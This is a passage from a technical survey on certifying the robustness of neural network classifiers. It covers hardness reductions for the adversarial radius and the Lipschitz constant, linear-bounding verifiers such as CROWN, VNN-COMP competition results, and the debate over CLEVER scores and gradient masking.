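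Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction that connects more directly to the radius. For a formula with $m$ clauses it yields a ReLU network $M$ with two hidden layers and these properties:

1. If all inputs are 0 or 1, $M$ is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies.
2. For any real inputs, $M$ is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1.
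3. If all inputs are ½, $M$ is zero.

The network does this by giving a variable and its negation separate values. The value of "$x$" is $2x - 1$ and the value of "not $x$" is $1 - 2x$, each clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so at most one of them is positive.

The reduction uses a classifier whose margin is $m - ½ - M(x)$ and measures the radius from the point where every input is ½. In the infinity-norm, every assignment of 0s and 1s lies at distance ½ from this point. If the formula is satisfiable, one of these assignments gives $M = m$ and a negative margin, so the radius is at most ½. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $M$ never exceeds $m - 1$, so the margin is at least ½ everywhere and the radius is infinite. Even an algorithm that could only distinguish a finite radius from an infinite one would therefore solve 3-SAT.

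### Approximating the radius

Weng and colleagues proved that the minimum adversarial distortion of a ReLU network in the 1-norm is hard even to approximate, including when a class change certainly exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, where they describe $n$ as the number of neurons and $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

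Their reduction starts from the set-cover problem. Given $n$ elements and $d$ sets that together contain them all, the task is to cover every element with as few sets as possible. Other researchers had already proved that approximating the smallest number within $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ is NP-hard. The network works as follows:

1. Each set $j$ has an input $u_j$, and all inputs start at zero. Raising $u_j$ to 1 means choosing the set.
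2. Two ReLUs turn $u_j$ into a value $t_j$ that is positive only if $u_j$ exceeds $1 - 1/d$. Raising an input halfway therefore achieves nothing.
3. Each element takes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, so its value is positive if and only if the choice covers it.
4. The output is the smallest of the element values. It is positive, and the class changes, if and only if the chosen sets cover everything.

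In the 1-norm, each chosen set adds just over $1 - 1/d$ to the distortion, so the minimum distortion is exactly $1 - 1/d$ times the size of the smallest cover. For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}, the smallest cover has two sets and the minimum distortion is $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$. Dividing a good approximation of the minimum distortion by $1 - 1/d$ would therefore give an equally good approximation of the size of the smallest cover. This relationship fails in the infinity-norm, because raising all inputs by the same amount produces no more distortion than raising one.

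In this proof, $n$ is the number of elements to cover, which is smaller than the number of neurons in the network. If the network has $n^c$ neurons for some constant $c$, the factor is $1/c$ times the logarithm of the number of neurons, so it is still logarithmic but has a smaller constant. Weng and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis alone. That bound is conditional because the hypothesis has not been proved.

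Even approximation ratios much larger than logarithmic can be hard to guarantee. If we subtract $m \cdot \max(0,\, x_1 - R)$ from the margin of the 3-SAT classifier above, with $k$ variables and some large number $R$, the class changes somewhere for every formula. In the 1-norm, the radius is at most $k/2$ if the formula is satisfiable and at least $R - ½$ if it is not. Writing down $R = 2^k$ takes only $k + 1$ binary digits, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximation ratio of $2^k/k$ on such networks.

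These proofs use specially constructed networks, but small random changes to the weights do not remove the difficulty. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian for ReLU networks with Gaussian noise added to every weight and constant. No sound and complete verifier for these networks runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

### Lower bounds from linear bounding

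Nothing in these results prevents a fast algorithm from giving a valid lower bound, as long as it comes with no promise about how close the bound is. One way to obtain such a bound is to divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant. Another is to enclose the network between two linear functions. Weng and colleagues call their version Fast-Lin, and it tests a radius $r$ as follows:

1. The value entering each unit of the first hidden layer is an affine function $w^\top x + b$ of the input. Over the ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, it ranges exactly over $w^\top x_0 + b \pm r\|w\|_*$. Call the ends $l$ and $u$.
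2. If $l \ge 0$, the unit is on throughout the ball and passes its value through. If $u \le 0$, it is off and outputs zero. Neither case needs any approximation.
3. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit can switch. Two parallel lines then enclose the ReLU:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l) \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u.$$

4. The next layer multiplies these outputs by weights and adds them up. For an upper bound on the sum, use the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative; for a lower bound, do the reverse. The sum now lies between two affine functions of the original input, and the dual norm gives their extremes over the ball.
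5. Those extremes are the $l$ and $u$ of the next layer. Repeat this to the output, where the last step bounds the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival.
6. If the lower bound on this difference is positive, no input in the ball can change to that rival. Bisection then finds the largest $r$ that passes.

The example network from the previous section, $g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$, shows how much this loses. At the origin, both units receive values between $-r$ and $r$, so the upper line is $½(z + r)$ and

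$$g(x) \;\ge\; 1 - r - ½(x_1 + x_2).$$

The largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ in the ball is $2r$, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ or $r$, depending on the norm:

| Norm | Lower bound on $g$ | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm | $1 - 2r$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2-norm | $1 - 1.71r$ | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| 1-norm | $1 - 1.5r$ | 0.667 | 1 |

The upper line meets the ReLU only at $z = -r$ and $z = r$. In the infinity-norm, the worst input is $(r, r)$, which has both units at one of these points, so the bound is exact. In the other norms, the worst input has at least one unit between these points, where the line overestimates the ReLU.

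In deeper networks these errors accumulate, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. For digit classifiers with 1,024 units per hidden layer, the average infinity-norm distortion found by an attack was 4 times the Fast-Lin bound with one hidden layer and 16 times the bound with three. The true minimum distortion lies between the bound and the attack's distortion. The method is fast, however, taking 37 seconds per image on one processor core for a CIFAR-10 network with five hidden layers and 10,240 hidden units.

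Later methods tighten the bounds. CROWN (2018) extended linear bounding to activation functions other than the ReLU. In step 3, the lower line need not be parallel to the upper one, because every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. CROWN's successor, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a poor optimum makes the bound looser but still sound.

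Linear bounding becomes complete when combined with branch and bound. If the bound is too weak to settle the question, the program picks a ReLU unit that can switch and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds improve. β-CROWN efficiently includes these case distinctions in the bounding, and GCP-CROWN adds linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations. Once every unit has a fixed state, a linear program gives an exact answer. With $k$ switchable units there can be $2^k$ cases, so the running time can grow exponentially, which is consistent with the problem being NP-hard.

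Verification usually requires checking far fewer cases. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, has a different core algorithm but also splits on ReLUs. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split on only about 10% of the 300 units to settle the rest, and it averaged no more than 69 nested splits on any property.

### How far complete verifiers reach

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems that year. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods just described, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck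 came second with 3,108. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, but doesn't use branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's number, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates branch and bound's contribution, because the designers of several problem sets had removed questions that CROWN alone can prove.

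The overall figure of 94% says little about large networks. Almost a third of the questions concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The results for individual sets vary much more:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
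| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and a verifier can divide such a small input space into pieces instead of splitting on units. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 questions about it allow only a single pixel to change.

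Progress has been large on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark set. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one property on 41 networks, and timed out on four more. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions on faster hardware, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Image classifiers remain difficult to verify even when they are trained to be provably robust. For a new set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. It could not decide 5% of the 60,000 cases. It did worst on a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, tested at a radius of 2/255 in the infinity-norm. There it proved that 60.3% of the images were correctly classified and safe, and it timed out on another 14.3%, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%.

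## How a Lipschitz constant yields a guaranteed radius

The verifiers described so far analyze a network layer by layer and repeat the analysis for every input. With a Lipschitz constant, most of the effort goes into finding the constant. Certifying an input then takes one evaluation of its scores and one division per rival class. The argument works for any kind of layer, provided that the constant is correct.

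### The certificate for each rival class

Let $y$ be the class that the classifier predicts at $x$, and let $g_j(x) = F_y(x) - F_j(x)$ be the gap between its score and that of a rival class $j$. Suppose that $g_j$ has Lipschitz constant $L_j$ in the norm that measures the perturbation. Then:

1. By the definition of the constant, $|g_j(x+\delta) - g_j(x)| \le L_j\|\delta\|$ for every perturbation $\delta$.
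2. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$, so $g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|$.
3. The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < g_j(x)/L_j$, so no such perturbation lets class $j$ catch up.
4. The prediction stays the same as long as every gap is positive, so the smallest of these quotients is a safe distance:

$$\rho(x) \;\ge\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

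Weng and colleagues prove the bound in this way, directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko had already derived a version for differentiable classifiers by integrating the gradient along the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$.

For a linear classifier, $L_j$ is the dual norm of $w_y - w_j$, and the bound equals the exact radius given earlier. For other classifiers, it is exact only if some gap shrinks at its maximum rate all the way from $x$ to the nearest tie. This is unusual in a network whose slope varies with the input.

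### One constant for the whole score vector

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, and each pair has its own constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a certificate from a single constant $L$ for the vector of all scores, with changes in both the input and the scores measured in the 2-norm:

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

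Suppose a perturbation lowers the winning score by $a$ and raises a rival's score by $b$. The gap then shrinks by $a + b$, while the constant guarantees only that $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le L\|\delta\|_2$. Under that limit, the sum is largest when $a$ and $b$ both equal $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, which makes it $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. With $m(x)$ for the margin, the certificate is

$$\rho(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

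The factor depends on the norm used to measure the change in the scores. It is 2 for the infinity-norm, because both scores can then move by the full $L\|\delta\|_2$ at once, and 1 for the 1-norm. For the 2-norm it is $\sqrt{2}$ rather than 2, because moving both scores by the full amount would move the score vector $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as $L$ allows.

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector is convenient, but it can certify a radius that is much too small when the scores rise and fall together. For example, suppose a classifier with one input has the scores $F_1(x) = 10x + 1$ and $F_2(x) = 9x$. Their difference, $x + 1$, has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius for the pair at $x = 0$ is 1. This is exact, since the scores tie at $x = -1$. The score vector has the constant $\sqrt{100 + 81} \approx 13.5$, which certifies a radius of only 0.053. Adding the constants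 of the two separate scores, 10 and 9, gives the same radius after rounding.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a way to bound the constants for the pairs with less computation, which they use in their experiments. The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so each gap is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. If the part of the network before the last layer has constant $L_{\text{sub}}$, then the gap between $y$ and $j$ has a constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y - w_j\|_2$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are rows of the last weight matrix. This requires one constant for the network and a simple calculation for each pair. In the example, it gives the exact radius of 1.

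### Constants that hold only near the input

A global constant reflects the steepest part of the function, which may be far from the input in question. As Hein and Andriushchenko point out, an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them, so its global constant would be large and its certificates poor almost everywhere. A local constant avoids this. Let $L_j(R)$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gap $g_j$ on the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. The derivation above still works for perturbations of size up to $R$, because $x$ and $x + \delta$ both lie in the ball. Outside the ball the function may be steeper, so the certificate cannot exceed $R$:

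$$\rho(x) \;\ge\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\; R \right\}.$$

The Lipschitz constant is usually small on a small ball, but the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius $R$. Enlarging the ball raises this limit, but the constant then stays the same or increases.

The network from the earlier sections, $g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$, shows both effects at the input $(-3, 0)$. The margin there is 1. The nearest tie in the 2-norm is at $(-3, 1)$, so the true radius is also 1.

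| Region where the constant holds | Constant | Margin / constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole plane | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| ball with $R = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ball with $R = 2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ball with $R = 5$ | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The global constant comes from the quadrant where both units are on. That quadrant is at distance 3 from the input, so it does not affect the nearest tie. Any $R$ from 1 to 3 excludes it and gives the exact radius. Hein and Andriushchenko choose $R$ by binary search. If the quotient is larger than $R$, they try a larger ball, and otherwise a smaller one.

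Even the best $R$ does not always give the true radius. At $(-1, -1)$ the margin is again 1 and the true radius is 2. A ball of radius 1 lies in the region where $g$ is constant, so it certifies 1. Slightly larger balls have Lipschitz constant 1 and also certify 1. Once $R$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, the Lipschitz constant rises to 1.414 and the certificate falls to 0.707. The best certificate is therefore half the true radius, because the formula applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole distance, including the flat part near the input.

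Using several balls can recover most of this loss. At distance $s$ from the input, the slope is at most $L(s)$, the local constant for the ball of radius $s$, so a perturbation of size $r$ lowers the margin by at most $\int_0^r L(s)\,ds$. For the input $(-1, -1)$, this integral reaches 1 when $r \approx 1.83$. This requires a valid constant for every ball, or at least for a sequence of them.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, take another route for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. (CLEVER is a robustness score discussed below.) They start from the slope at the input itself and limit how quickly it can change. Let $b$ be the dual norm of the gradient of the gap at $x$, and let $a$ be the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives within the ball of radius $R$. The gap at distance $r$ is then at least $g_j(x) - br - \tfrac{1}{2}ar^2$,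 which stays non-negative up to

$$r = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g_j(x)}}{a},$$

again with $R$ as the upper limit. This can help where the function is flat at the input and steepens gradually. It does not apply to ReLU networks, whose slope jumps at the kinks.

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the radii guaranteed by local and global constants for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. On average, the radius from the global constant was between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local one, depending on the data and the training method. However, their global constant was only an upper bound, the product of the norms of the two layers' weights. Some of the difference may therefore arise because that bound is loose, not because the slope varies between inputs.

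Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate the sources of the loss for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. They compared the constant they could compute with the steepest gradient they found anywhere, then with the steepest gradient near each input, and finally compared the resulting radius with the distance at which an attack succeeded. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained to have a small constant relative to its margins:

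| Source of the loss | Ordinary network | Network trained for certification |
|---|---|---|
| computed constant instead of the global one | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| local certificate instead of the attack's distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The factors for the individual steps are estimates, because a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest, but the total loss does not depend on that search. In the ordinary network, the median distance at which the attack succeeded was 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius of 0.012. Almost all of this loss seems to come from the computed constant. The network trained for certification had a median certified radius of 1.02, so half of the test images had a proved radius larger than the ordinary network's median attack distance.

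### From a grid of tests to every point in between

A certificate at one input covers a ball around it, and certificates at many neighbouring inputs can together cover a larger region. A finite number of tests can then prove a statement about infinitely many points. Wu and colleagues do this with a regular grid of spacing $\tau$ around the original input:

1. Every point of the region lies within half a cell diagonal of some grid point. With $n$ inputs, this distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\,\tau$ in the 2-norm and $\tfrac{1}{2}\tau$ in the infinity-norm.
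2. At each grid point, the program computes the margin and divides it by a Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues use the sum of the constants of the two competing scores.
3. If the quotient is at least half the diagonal, all points closest to this grid point have the same class as the grid point.
4. If every grid point passes and has the original class, the whole region is safe.

For the example at $(-3, 0)$, take the global constant 1.414 and a grid with spacing 0.1. Half the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.0707, so a grid point passes if its margin is at least $1.414 \times 0.0707 = 0.1$. Near the input, every grid point with $x_2 \le 0.9$ passes. These points cover everything up to $x_2 = 0.95$, so the ball of radius 0.95 is safe. Applying the same constant once, at the centre, certified a radius of only 0.707. The grid takes about 300 evaluations of the network instead of one. Halving the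 spacing raises the proved radius to 0.975 and roughly quadruples the number of evaluations.

Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that if every grid point in the search region passes the test in step 3, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point exceeds the maximal safe radius by at most half a diagonal. But this condition cannot hold when a class boundary crosses the region. Two neighbouring grid points on opposite sides of the boundary are $\tau$ apart, and if both passed, the point halfway between them would have to belong to both classes, which is possible only in an exact tie. One can therefore use the theorem to prove that a region contains no adversarial example, but not to measure a finite radius to the stated accuracy. To get a lower bound, one has to prove larger and larger balls safe until a grid point fails.

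The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With only two values for each of the 784 pixels of a digit, the grid has $2^{784}$ points, or about $10^{236}$. Wu and colleagues therefore use A* search to explore the grid outwards from the original image. At each point, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the remaining distance to a change of class. The search continues from the point where this bound plus the distance already covered is smallest. For an image of a 4, it gave a lower bound of 0.012 in the 2-norm, while a separate random search found an adversarial example at distance 2.84, about 240 times as far away. The bounds are this far apart even though single steps of the search for the lower bound could take hours. Wu and colleagues take the constants as given, so the lower bound is guaranteed only if those constants are valid.

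A regular grid also spends as many tests on flat parts of the function as on dangerous ones. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, choose each test according to the results so far. Suppose a function $w$ of one variable has Lipschitz constant $K$, and its values at two neighbouring test points $s < t$ are known. From each of these points, the function can fall no faster than a line of slope $K$. The two lines meet between the points at the height

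$$\frac{w(s) + w(t)}{2} - \frac{K(t - s)}{2},$$

and $w$ cannot be lower than this anywhere between $s$ and $t$. Over all the test points, the lines form a saw-tooth curve below the function. The algorithm always tests the function next at the lowest tooth, which splits that tooth into two higher ones. It stops when the lowest tooth is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found. To prove safety, it is enough that every tooth is above zero.

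On the segment from $(-3, -0.9)$ to $(-3, 0.9)$, with $K = 1.414$, the margin of the example network takes five tests:

| Tested value of $x_2$ | Margin there | Lowest tooth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.1 | −0.72 |
| 0.318 | 0.682 | −0.02 |
| −0.178 | 1 | −0.02 |
| 0.815 | 0.185 | 0.08 |

After the fifth test, the margin is provably at least 0.08 on the whole segment. Its true minimum there is 0.1.

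With several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest the searches. Each value they test for the first input requires a complete search over the second, and so on, so the work again grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The work hardly depends on the size of the network, because the algorithm uses only the network's outputs. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the search took 1.8 seconds, while Reluplex had timed out on the same problem in an earlier study that used a more powerful computer. On images of 14 by 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let only eight pixels vary. In one image of a zero, the network's confidence in "0" stayed between 74.36% and 99.98% for all values of those eight pixels, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The confidences of all classes add up to 100%, so no other class could overtake "0".

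These proofs need a valid $K$, and a smaller valid $K$ makes the search faster. To speed it up, Ruan and colleagues replace $K$ during the search with the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring test points, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. They show that this estimate is large enough in the limit of infinitely many tests, but a real run stops after finitely many and may miss a steep dip between two test points. If the function has the same value at every point tested so far, their formula gives $K = 0$, the saw-tooth becomes a flat line, and the search ends with an apparent proof that the function is constant. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) updates the constant with the same formula. A search that uses a proved upper bound throughout avoids this problem but may need many more tests.

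### When the constant is only an estimate

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by some factor shrinks the certified radius by the same factor, but the certificate remains valid. At $(-3, 0)$, where the true radius is 1, a constant of 10 certifies a radius of 0.1. An underestimate enlarges the radius, and the result is no longer a proof. At the same point, an estimate of 0.5 gives a radius of 2, although the class changes just beyond $(-3, 1)$. Because certificates are often loose, an inflated radius may still lie below the true one, but nobody can tell this from the inflated radius alone.

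Sampling tends to produce underestimates, because the steepest gradient in a sample is at most as steep as the steepest gradient in the region. In 2018 Weng and colleagues tried to correct for this with statistics. Their score is called CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". For a given input and rival class, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R = 5$ around the input.
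2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the two scores, take its dual norm, and keep only the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and the fitted end serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the gap at the input by this estimate. The score is the result, or $R$ if that is smaller.

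The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a non-trivial distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the gradients of a Lipschitz function are bounded. In every experiment, a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject this distribution for at least 93% of the images.

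That test is weak support for the estimate because it checks whether the bulk of the maxima has the right shape, while the constant depends on the upper end of their distribution, where there may be no samples. The theorem also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant on each linear piece, so with enough samples the maximum equals the largest of finitely many values, and there is no non-trivial limiting distribution. With fewer samples, the samples may miss a steep piece that fills a tiny part of the ball.

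CLEVER was nevertheless practical on networks far too large for the verifiers of the time. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, two classifiers for the large ImageNet photograph collection. Weng and colleagues found that 50 to 100 batches were usually enough. An older method by Wood and Zhang, which estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of sample points, failed on much smaller networks. On a convolutional digit classifier, it gave an average radius of 7.9 for the highest-scoring wrong class, although an attack needed only 1.5. Two random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely lie along the steepest direction, so the slope between them is usually too low, whereas a gradient gives the steepest slope at its point.

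On average, the scores looked plausible as lower bounds. These are the results for the three ImageNet networks in the 2-norm:

| Network | Average score, highest-scoring wrong class | Average attack distance, same class | Images with a score above the attack distance, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 4% |
| MobileNet | 0.144 | 0.190 | 4% |

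The last column shows that the score is not always a lower bound. For a quarter of the images, the attack on Inception-v3 found an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues reply that the difference was fairly small in these cases. But on a small CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the wrong class that the network ranked highest was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.262. Only a comparison with an attack can reveal such errors, and it misses those where the attack does badly. The score therefore cannot be relied on to warn about attacks that nobody has found yet, which is the use Weng and colleagues proposed for it.

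### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* how a fragile network could get an excellent CLEVER score. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples, by design or by accident, although the examples still exist. Goodfellow's example rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to an ordinary network. The rounded image looks the same, and the network remains about as vulnerable as before. But the rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would sample only zero gradients and treat the classifier as constant.

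A staircase has jumps, so it is not Lipschitz and the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz, with a very large constant, and shortening the ramps can make the chance of sampling any of them arbitrarily small. For a function of one input whose ramps take up a billionth of the interval, all 512,000 samples would miss them with a probability of 99.95%.

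Goodfellow adds that gradients can also vanish without a staircase, because rounding can turn the tiny gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit into exactly zero. The CLEVER score does not show when this has happened, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. The abstract objects more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

Weng and colleagues answered in October 2018 that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know how the network processes its input. If the network starts with a staircase or another masking step, the designers can run this step normally but leave it out when they compute the gradient. Other researchers had introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, to attack masked networks. Weng and colleagues also pointed out that CLEVER uses the scores before the final sigmoid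 or softmax, which avoids the saturation these functions cause, and that random samples can fall outside small regions with masked gradients.

The test used 100 images and two kinds of masking on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. For the highest-scoring wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the colours were reduced to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Masking therefore did not inflate the scores once the evaluators had corrected for it.

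The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about and can bypass. Goodfellow had already suggested that a user aware of the staircase could remove it. The reply does not solve the problem of unnoticed masking, and the score is still an estimate rather than a bound. The correction also adds an approximation, because it uses gradients from the network without the masking step. The ImageNet results above show that the score could exceed the true radius even for networks without deliberate masking.

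CLEVER is now mainly of historical interest as a way of certifying robustness. Researchers who need a guarantee for a particular input use sound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. When they use Lipschitz constants, they replace sampled estimates with proved upper bounds, because the certificate remains valid even if the bound is far too large. They use upper bounds rather than the exact constant because computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

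## Why computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard

Computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant means finding its steepest linear piece, and $n$ hidden units can produce up to $2^n$ pieces. In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant exactly for every ReLU network, or even for every ReLU network with one hidden layer.

### The reduction of Scaman and Virmaux

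An instance of their decision problem, LIP-CST, consists of two weight matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ and a number $\ell \ge 0$. The matrices define the network

$$f(x) = M_2 \max(0,\; M_1 x),$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate. The network is bias-free, meaning that its layers add no constants. The question is whether its Lipschitz constant is at most $\ell$, with the 2-norm on both inputs and outputs. Anyone who can compute the constant can answer by comparing two numbers, so computing it is at least as hard as answering the question.

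The proof starts from an optimisation problem. Given vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with $n$ coordinates each, find the largest value of

$$q(\sigma) = \sum_i (h_i^\top \sigma)^2$$

over all vectors $\sigma$ whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. These vectors form a hypercube. Maximising $q$ is the same as minimising $-q$, which is a concave quadratic function, and this problem is NP-hard even if the $h_i$ are linearly independent. The reduction turns it into a question about a network:

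1. Use $h_1, \dots, h_n$ as the columns of $M_1$. Let the first row of $M_2$ consist of ones and the rest of zeros, so that the network simply adds up the outputs of its hidden units.
2. Describe an activation pattern by a vector $\sigma$, with $\sigma_k = 1$ if unit $k$ is on and $\sigma_k = 0$ if it is off. The gradient is then the sum of the rows of $M_1$ that belong to the units that are on. Its $i$-th coordinate is $h_i^\top\sigma$, so its squared length is $q(\sigma)$.
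3. Because the $h_i$ are linearly independent, $M_1 x$ can take any value. Every activation pattern therefore occurs at some input, and the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest $q(\sigma)$ over all vectors of zeros and ones.
4. Fractional coordinates cannot give a larger value. If all coordinates but one stay fixed, $q$ is a quadratic function of the remaining one, and the coefficient of the square is not negative. Such a function is largest at an end of the interval, so each coordinate in turn can move to 0 or 1 without lowering $q$.

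The squared Lipschitz constant therefore equals the maximum of $q$ on the hypercube. (The paper's supplement calls $q(\sigma)$ the spectral norm of the gradient matrix. It is the square of that norm, and the next line of the proof treats it as such.)

For example, take $h_1 = (2, -1)$ and $h_2 = (0, 1)$. The rows of $M_1$ are $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the network is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x_1) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1).$$

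Here $q(\sigma) = (2\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2 + \sigma_2^2$. Its value is 0 with both units off, 4 with only the left one on, 2 with only the right one on, and 2 with both on. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Switching on the right-hand unit as well shortens the gradient, because the two rows point in partly opposite directions. With many units, whether switching one on lengthens or shortens the gradient depends on which others are on, so deciding them one at a time can lead to a pattern that doesn't maximize $q$.

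Scaman and Virmaux ask whether the constant is at most $\ell$, so the answer is "no" when the maximum of $q$ is large. In later papers, the question is usually whether the constant is at least a given threshold. That version is in NP for these networks, because a set of rows with a long enough sum is a short proof that the answer is "yes". Both versions can be answered by computing the constant.

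Scaman and Virmaux cite a handbook for the hardness of the optimisation problem itself. A reduction from a more familiar problem, finding the maximum cut of a graph, is easier to check in full. It requires only a formula for the Lipschitz constant of networks like the one above.

### The constant as the longest sum of vectors

Let $a_r$ be the vector of weights with which hidden unit $r$ multiplies the input, and let the network add up the outputs of its $n$ units:

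$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \max(0,\; a_r^\top x).$$

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the 2-norm Lipschitz constant of this network is the greatest length that a sum of some of the vectors $a_r$ can have:

$$L = \max_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, n\}} \Big\| \sum_{r \in S} a_r \Big\|_2 .$$

The proof does not require linear independence. Let $z_S$ be the sum of the vectors in $S$, and let $R$ be the maximum length of $z_S$ over all $S$.

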